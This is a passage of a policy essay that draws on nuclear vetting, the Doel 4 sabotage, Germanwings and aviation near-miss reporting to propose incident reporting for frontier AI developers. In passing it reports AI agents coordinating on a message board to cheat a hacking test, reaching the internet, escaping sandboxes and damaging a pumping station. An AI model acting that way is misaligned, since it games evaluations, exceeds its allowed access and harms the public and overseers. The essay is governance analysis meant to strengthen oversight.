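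Workers with access to the plant may face a random drug or alcohol test at any time. They must report their own arrests, and the plant trains them to notice and report odd behaviour in one another, a practice called behavioural observation. A supervisor reviews each worker every year, and the company repeats parts of the background investigation at least every five years, or more often for the most sensitive jobs.

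The NRC requires each plant to have an insider mitigation programme that combines vetting, drug testing, cyber defences and physical security. The programme is meant to prevent an insider whom the vetting missed from damaging the reactor core or the spent fuel. The two-person rule is one of the safeguards against such an insider. For example, an operator in one of a plant's two alarm stations can't switch off a sensor or unlock a protected door without the agreement of an operator in the other.

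Some of these controls would become lighter under the proposed rule:

| Control | Now | Under the June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history | At hiring and at each reinvestigation | At hiring only |
| Supervisor's review | Every year | Every year only for staff whom the supervisor rarely sees |
| Criminal record | Repeated at fixed intervals | Repeated less often if the plant receives automatic notices of new arrests |
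| Random drug tests | Equal to half the workforce each year | Fewer for most staff outside critical safety and security jobs |
| Audit of the vetting programme | Every 24 months, or 12 for contractors | Every 36 months, or 24 for contractors |

The package, which also covers guards, barriers and fuel storage, would save the industry and the agency about $45 million to $52 million a year. Some of the changes are sensible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has found that repeating credit checks adds little and that criminal-record updates and behavioural observation detect problems better. This finding comes from the agency's experience rather than a controlled study, because insider sabotage is too rare to measure, but the agency has more experience than any AI developer. A developer with limited money should probably spend it on helping staff report concerns before paying for repeated financial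 checks.

The proposal also scales vetting to the harm a saboteur could cause. If a reactor's design would prevent sabotage from causing a dangerous release, even if nobody intervened, its staff would not need psychological assessments or full training in behavioural observation. AI developers could similarly reserve the most intrusive checks for people who work with their most capable models.

The cuts to inspection are more worrying. The NRC is retiring 8 of its 11 security inspection procedures, including the ones for access authorization and fitness for duty, and moving their most important parts into two new ones, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Nuclear News also reported that routine security inspection at a plant would fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. Inspectors will still sample access control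 and fitness for duty, but they will have a little over half as much time.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites the long record of existing plants to justify many of its changes. It also asked the public whether new operators, who have no such record, should get the same regulatory relief. That question applies even more strongly to AI developers, who should adopt the rules that produced the plants' good record before adopting the relaxed versions.

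### The sabotage at Doel 4

On 5 August 2014, somebody opened a valve at Doel 4, a Belgian reactor near Antwerp, and about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil drained out of its steam turbine. The valve was designed to let staff empty the oil quickly in a fire. Without oil, the turbine overheated and was severely damaged, and the reactor shut down automatically. The turbine is outside the nuclear part of the plant, and no radiation escaped. Within about ten days, the operator, Electrabel, said it suspected deliberate tampering.

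The reactor stayed shut until December. Estimates of the total cost, including lost electricity, range from about $100 million to $200 million. Federal prosecutors took over the investigation because they could not rule out terrorism. They never publicly established who had opened the valve or why, and nobody has been convicted.

The investigation also drew attention to a contractor who had passed the security checks and worked at Doel, then left in 2012 to fight in Syria. He reportedly died there before the sabotage, so he was not involved. But his case showed that security checks assess people only as they are at the time, and that plants also need a way to detect later changes in cleared workers.

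After the sabotage, Belgium's plants added cameras, restricted access further and stopped letting people enter certain areas alone. These were good changes, because the saboteur was almost certainly somebody with permission to be there. Stricter vetting might not have stopped that person, but a second person in the room probably would have. Belgium later put soldiers and then specially trained police at its nuclear sites, which protects mainly against outsiders.

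Under US rules, an event like the one at Doel would require a call within four hours because of the shutdown, and probably within an hour once staff suspected tampering. The plant could report what had happened without naming anyone, so reporting would have worked well at Doel even though the person responsible was never identified. AI developers have an advantage in identifying the person, because a computer can record which account gave each command, while a hand-turned valve keeps no such record. They lose that advantage if staff share accounts or administrators can edit the logs.

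The Doel sabotage also shows the danger of guarding only against the worst case. Nuclear security concentrates on the reactor core and the fuel, and it protected them at Doel, but the saboteur severely damaged a machine that mattered less for safety. A developer that puts its best controls around model weights might similarly leave its training data or evaluation systems open to anyone with a staff account.

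### Ortega's proposal

A system like nuclear power's might also work for AI. Ortega (2025), of Apollo Research, argues for one in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. He calls a sector "security-critical" if its worst accidents or attacks could kill thousands of people within months. His examples are nuclear power, aviation and dual-use biology (research, for example on dangerous viruses, that could also help someone cause an epidemic). He cites a 1975 NRC estimate that the worst nuclear power accident could cause up to 3,000 deaths soon afterward and 60,000 later deaths from cancer. He expects frontier AI to become security-critical because it could help people make biological weapons or attack power grids, or could escape human control.

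His regime has three phases. Before releasing a model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in this case. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help an amateur attack critical infrastructure, then find that somebody is using it to plan an attack on a substation. This is an incident even if the attack never happens, because it puts the claim in doubt.

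In the second phase, the developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovery, and the agency coordinates the response. In the third, the agency investigates the cause, with access to the model and the company's records, and can order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. In Ortega's example, an attacker uses a model to write deceptive emails to grid employees. The developer notifies the agency after six hours, and the agency warns the grid's operators. Twenty days later, the agency begins an investigation, finds the trick that got past the model's filter, and requires all developers to test against it.

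Ortega supports each phase with precedents. In 2024 the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut reported that a barrier meant to contain radiation had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign that the reactor would melt down. A US laboratory that works with genetically modified organisms must report an escape from containment within 24 hours, even if nobody falls ill. This rule is probably a better precedent for AI than anything in nuclear power, because an AI agent that gets out of its sandbox has also escaped containment, even if it harms nobody.

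The definition handles some difficult situations well, such as an engineer stealing a model's weights. If the developer's safety case depends on filters that block dangerous requests, the theft undermines it, because a thief can run the model without the filters. The developer would have to report the theft within a day, even if no one had been hurt.

The definition also has an obvious weakness, because a company that claims less has less to report. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as a claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. He leaves open how strong the evidence against a claim must be to require a report. If a developer claims that its filters are robust, users who find ways around them might weaken that claim every day, and the agency could receive more reports than it can handle.

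A larger gap is that the regime covers only models that the public can use, which would leave out the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write cases for internal models as well, and after the events of 2026 those look more urgent than cases for public models.

Ortega's central argument is also weaker than it appears. If two technologies could kill equally many people, that is a good reason to regulate both strictly, but the same procedures won't necessarily work for both. His better evidence is that nuclear plants, airlines and biology laboratories all use early notification, near-miss reports and outside investigation despite being very different, so these features probably don't depend on the details of reactors.

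### What would carry over to AI developers

The United States has fewer than 100 operating reactors, and most have kept the same basic design for decades. When one plant finds a faulty valve, another may have the same valve, and the lesson will still be useful in ten years. The NRC issued new fire rules in 1980, five years after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. An AI developer would have replaced its models many times in that period. An agency overseeing AI would therefore have to issue provisional warnings within days and accept that some will be wrong.

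Inspectors are harder to replace. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps two resident inspectors at every operating plant, who can walk into the control room and ask why an alarm is off. It will keep them even though staff recommended changes that would cut direct inspection hours by 38%. There are few enough frontier developers for the same arrangement to work, and an inspector with access to the logs could cover offices in several cities. But there would be a shortage of people who understand the systems. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, one of the NRC's commissioners told Congress in May that even the NRC is losing its most experienced staff. A new AI agency would compete for staff with the companies it inspects, and Ortega does not address its technical capacity.

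Physical security carries over least well from nuclear plants to AI developers. Nuclear fuel is heavy and radioactive, and it can be counted, so a theft leaves a gap in the inventory. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, and a search at the gate won't find a file that left through the network. But the two-person rule may work better at a developer than at a plant, because software can hold a request to copy the weights until a second person approves it, whereas two technicians have to walk to a valve together.

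The NRC's calls and inspections also work because a plant can't operate without a licence. In 1987 the agency shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed shut for about two years. No US developer needs a licence to train a model, and the states' fines are small. California's proposed shutdown orders would come closer to the NRC's power, but they would apply only in an emergency, and operators sleeping on duty would not have qualified as one.

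Lawmakers could borrow the eight-hour rule on safety systems without creating a licence. Each developer would list the controls that keep its most dangerous models contained, such as the sandbox, the network gateway, the monitors and the shutdown mechanism, and would call the government when one of them could have failed to do its job. The developer would not have to call if an independent backup was working, as at a nuclear plant. A second copy of the same monitoring model would not count as independent. In the mock water utility example, the developer would have to call as soon as an engineer found the open route to the internet, even if no agent had used it.

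## Near-miss reporting and accident investigation in aviation

US aviation splits safety work among three agencies, whereas a US nuclear plant reports incidents to the same agency that can shut it down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the safety rules, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, and NASA collects confidential reports of close calls from pilots and other staff.

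In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but there was no mechanism for passing the warning to other airlines (NASA, 2021). Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crash led the FAA to start a reporting programme the following spring, which it soon handed to NASA.

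### What an airline must report immediately

An airline must notify the NTSB immediately, by the fastest means available, after any accident, meaning a flight on which someone dies or is seriously injured or the aircraft is substantially damaged. The same duty applies to the serious incidents listed in eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, the online text of the federal rules. These include a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, a pilot too ill to fly, the loss of more than half the cockpit displays and an airliner landing on a taxiway.

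The airline must then preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and every internal document about the event until the NTSB releases them. It files a written report within ten days of an accident, with a statement from each crew member. For a listed incident, it files a report only if the NTSB requests one.

US law requires airlines to report a short list of incidents that a crew can recognize on the spot. Many of these may harm nobody, so the law covers some near misses. NASA still receives about 100,000 voluntary reports a year, so the compulsory list hasn't stopped people from reporting other things. This weakens the Frontier Model Forum's argument that broad mandatory triggers may discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily. The comparison is imperfect because the legal duty falls on the airline, while most voluntary reports come from individuals.

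### How NASA handles a confidential report

Suppose a pilot approaching a large airport at night lines up with a taxiway instead of the runway. She sees the lights of waiting aircraft and climbs away. Because she never landed, her airline probably doesn't have to notify the NTSB. But her mistake was dangerous and may have broken a rule. She can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs with FAA funding.

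Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA doesn't let them hold ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline. If a report describes a continuing hazard, such as faded markings, they remove the identifying details and alert whoever can fix it. They combine reports about the same event, such as one from a pilot and one from the control tower. They may also phone the person who filed a report with questions.

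The reporter's name and contact details are on a separate strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the report with the date and time when it arrives. After the analysis, NASA returns the strip to the reporter and destroys the original report. If the analysts chose the report for full analysis, a version without identifying details goes into a public database. This process avoids the main drawback of anonymity because the analysts can contact the reporter with questions before NASA returns the strip.

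The FAA promises in its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) not to ask NASA for information that could identify anyone in these reports. It may still hear about the taxiway from the control tower. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she is unqualified or incompetent.
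- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip gives her that proof. If she had instead reported a crime or an accident, NASA would have sent the report, with her name attached, to the FAA and to either the Justice Department (for a crime) or the NTSB (for an accident).

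Pilots often file reports to get this waiver, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The waiver therefore brings in information that pilots might not report out of goodwill alone. It also skews the reports towards events for which someone feared a penalty, so the number of reports about a hazard is a poor measure of how common it is.

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 8,800 a month, compared with about 400 a month in the early years. By the end of that year it had received nearly 2.07 million reports in total and issued 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Many alerts lead to small fixes. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots could misread in bad weather. Turning reports into alerts on this scale requires a permanent expert staff, which a state office that receives AI incident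 reports may not have.

### Investigation without blame

The NTSB can't fine an airline or change a rule. It investigates accidents and makes recommendations, which the FAA may reject. Because the board doesn't regulate aviation, it can criticize the regulator freely. An FAA investigation would require the agency to judge its own conduct. After the TWA crash, the NTSB said one contributing factor was the FAA's failure to clarify air-traffic terms that it knew pilots misunderstood.

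Investigators avoid assigning blame partly because people who expect punishment say less. If they look for a culprit, they may also stop at the pilot and miss the confusing instruction that caused her mistake. US law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can still use the underlying facts. Wei and Heim add that companies have a reason to take part in NTSB investigations because participants get access to what investigators learn.

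*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could oversee AI models in use, recommends the same separation for AI. Without it, the study warns, operators tend to suppress incident reports and regulators tend to politicize them. The warning is plausible, but proving it would require comparing industries with and without a separate investigator. The August investigation at OpenAI gives a more concrete reason for separation. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's invitation and accepted limits on what they could examine and quote. A board like the NTSB could have demanded the training records and interviewed the staff who were on call on 27 June.

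### The Germanwings crash

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf waited until the captain left the cockpit, then locked the door and deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. He was an insider because his job gave him access to the controls, although he had an illness that should have kept him from flying.

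The table follows BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report of the French accident investigation authority.

| Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation medical authorities | He had suffered severe depression in 2008–09 | Renewed his medical certificate every year, on condition that it lapsed if he relapsed |
| Private physician | An anxiety disorder in February 2015 and a possible psychosis on 10 March | Recommended hospital treatment but told no authority |
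| Psychiatrist | He needed antidepressants and sleeping medication | Prescribed them but told no authority |
| Co-pilot | He was ill, and a relapse would invalidate his certificate | Did not contact an aviation doctor |
| Germanwings | Nothing about his relapse; it did not receive all his sick notes | Let him fly |
| Pilots who flew with him | Nothing that worried them | Raised no concerns |

Those who could have grounded the Germanwings co-pilot knew almost nothing about his illness, and the people who knew most had a duty of confidentiality. BEA, the French accident investigator, thought he probably feared losing his right to fly. He had no specific insurance to cover the income he would lose with it, and German rules gave doctors no clear guidance on when public safety outweighs a patient's privacy. According to West Hawaii Today's *Germanwings crash*, relatives of the dead told reporters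 that several people could have raised the alarm.

A scheme like NASA's would not have helped, because it protects people who report honest mistakes and removes names from their reports. To prevent this crash, someone had to identify a particular person to the airline. When the voice recording suggested a deliberate act, European law required BEA to pass the relevant evidence to the judicial authorities immediately, though it could continue its own no-blame inquiry.

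The BEA recommended clear rules requiring doctors to inform the authorities when a patient's health is very likely to endanger the public. To give pilots less reason to hide an illness, it also proposed peer support, help for those who lose their licence on medical grounds, and conditions under which pilots could fly while taking antidepressants. Its medical experts advised against in-depth psychological testing of every pilot because they thought it would be neither productive nor cost-effective. Their advice is consistent with the earlier calculation on insider alarms, in which most of the people flagged were innocent.

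Johann Reuss, of Germany's accident investigation agency, did not accept the recommendations on privacy. He said "there is no need to change the law" and preferred to give doctors checklists, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Germanwings crash* (2016). His caution is defensible because a pilot who expects his doctor to report him may stop seeing a doctor. Still, BEA's combination of a reporting duty for doctors and income protection for pilots seems better than either measure alone. Pilots would hide illness more often if doctors had to report it and their income were not protected, while income protection alone would not have swayed a man who was determined to fly.

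The cockpit door also mattered on this flight, because a design meant to stop hijackers kept the captain out. BEA made no recommendation on the door or on keeping two people in the cockpit, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Should pilots have to go through tougher medical screenings?*. A developer has a similar weakness if one administrator can lock every colleague out of a system.

Frontier developers can borrow from the measures on self-reporting. Suppose a criminal group threatens an engineer who can copy model weights. She should be able to tell a designated person, lose her access the same day and keep her salary while the company and the police deal with the threat. Her manager needs to know only that her access has changed. If she is likely to be dismissed for speaking up, she will probably stay quiet, as the co-pilot did.

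### What nine industries have in common

Wei and Heim asked how far lessons like these apply to AI. They chose nine US industries with well-developed incident reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They used the literature on these industries and on AI governance to identify seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ, then classified selected systems from each industry. The table applies their dimensions to the two aviation channels.

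| Dimension | Notice to the NTSB | Report to NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | The aircraft's operator to an investigator | Individuals to a neutral agency |
| Type of incident | Mainly safety | Safety |
| Level of harm | Accidents and listed serious incidents | Mostly hazards and near misses |
| Enforcement | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open | Confidential, then anonymous |
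| What happens afterwards | Investigation and recommendations | Alerts, studies and a public database |

Across the nine industries, mandatory reports usually concern severe harm and go to a regulator, which can use them to hold companies to account. Voluntary reports mostly cover near misses and often go to a body without power to punish, because a threat of fines would discourage reporting. Wei and Heim conclude that mandatory reporting alone may not be enough for learning.

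Incident reports can come from many kinds of people. An estimated 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and birds or other wildlife reach the FAA's systems. Most of these reports come through one channel, but at least ten others contribute. In a European poll, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time. Victims of an AI incident will similarly tend to contact the firm whose product they were using, so that firm needs a way to pass reports to the model's developer.

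The study has clear limits, most of which Wei and Heim acknowledge. They did not weigh costs against benefits, and they looked only at the United States. Because they chose industries for their robust reporting, the sample can show how reporting systems work but not how much safer they make an industry.

Wei and Heim also doubt that NASA's success is easy to copy. The voluntary railway scheme was modelled on the aviation one and NASA ran both, but only 23 companies joined the railway scheme, so a trusted neutral agency was not enough. Some railway companies left because they thought the scheme achieved little. In aviation, the FAA had involved the industry early in the design, and pilots get something valuable for each report.

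### Anonymity with only a few developers

NASA can protect a pilot who reports a wrong approach at a large airport by removing the names, because any of thousands of pilots might have written the report. Removing names would have given less protection to someone reporting that agents had used an improvised message board to cheat on a hacking test. Few companies run such tests, so readers would have identified OpenAI almost immediately, and perhaps a dozen people inside the company would have seen the board. The employer also holds the logs, which show who opened the relevant files.

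*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a study of incident reporting for AI agents, suggests replacing narrative text with standard categories broad enough that each contains many reports, and acknowledges that this sacrifices detail. With so few frontier developers, a lot of detail would be lost. A category such as "agent exceeded its permissions" would hide who reported the incident but wouldn't help an engineer elsewhere find the same vulnerability. It would be better to write several versions of each report, as the study also suggests, with broad categories for the public and more detail for those who need to reproduce the problem. Combining reports over several months would hide their source a little better, but urgent warnings can't wait that long.

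A reporting scheme for AI engineers would also need a different source of protection. Reporting protects a pilot from the FAA, which can suspend her licence, but an AI engineer has no licence to lose and mostly fears her employer. Airlines and the FAA run some other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which can defend members who report, but Wei and Heim note that unions are virtually non-existent in the AI industry. Whistleblower laws protect only some employees, and mainly when they report serious dangers or breaches of the law, so they may not cover a near miss.

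A confidential channel could still have been useful in May 2026, when a team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. A member of that team who wasn't satisfied with the company's response could have told an outside analyst, who might have noticed a similar report from another laboratory. NIST would be a suitable host for the channel because, like NASA in aviation, it has no power to punish the industry, and its specialist centre already invites developers to report near misses. NIST would also need to accept reports from individual employees and conceal their identities from their employers.

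Developers already have some private channels with one another. In its safety index, the Future of Life Institute (2025) described an agreement among firms including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but found it unclear how the firms used the agreement. United's warning stayed inside the company in 1974, and outsiders cannot check whether AI developers now share warnings much more widely.

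### Should candid reports have legal protection?

A candid report could help people sue the developer that wrote it, and the developer may fear those lawsuits even more than fines. OpenAI already faces two lawsuits over the conduct of its agents, one of them from California's Attorney General. Wei and Heim cite evidence that firms that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. Investigators would then lose the underlying facts as well as the candid report.

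Several proposals would reduce this fear. Abraham and colleagues suggest safe harbours, under which a company that discloses a near miss would receive liability protection or regulatory credit for good faith. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to the EU's aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reporting with a "just culture". Under a just culture, staff aren't punished for honest mistakes but remain responsible for gross negligence and deliberate violations. The EU rules also require the removal of identifying details. They show that reporters can be protected even when reporting is mandatory, and the study suggests a similar approach for serious incidents under the AI Act.

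CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, and adding an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. It warns against relying on voluntary reports alone, which in health care missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared. Hoefer mentions a paper from the research organization GovAI that recommends covering near misses and encouraging candid, early reports.

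Immunity from damages in return for a report would give an AI company much more protection than airlines have, so aviation isn't a precedent for it. The FAA's waiver protects a person from a fine or suspension for an inadvertent violation. It doesn't cover accidents, and it doesn't stop passengers from suing the airline.

Immunity would also leave victims to pay for damage that the developer caused. A town whose pumping station was flooded by an agent would still need to repair it, however promptly and honestly the developer reported the incident. Lawsuits matter more in AI than in aviation, because AI developers need no licence and state fines are small. A company that could cancel its liability by filing a report would have less reason to spend on prevention, and it might report every minor oddity to protect itself.

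The case for protection is much stronger for near misses because there is no victim who could lose compensation. Wei and Heim also describe a consensus among researchers that reporting one's own near miss should not lead to punishment. Lawmakers could bar the use of a near-miss report as evidence while leaving the company's logs and emails available to courts, much as CISA's proposed rule does for cyber incidents. They could also waive fines for the reported event if the company sent the report within a few days and had not acted deliberately.

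Protection for a near-miss report should depend on the developer fixing the problem within a reasonable time. Suppose a developer reports in March that an agent tried to log in to a water utility, but does nothing to fix the problem. In June, another copy of the agent gets in and shuts off the pumps. The March report would be excellent evidence of negligence, but a permanent shield would protect the company even though it had ignored its own warning. The FAA's five-year condition similarly gives a pilot the benefit of the doubt once but not repeatedly.
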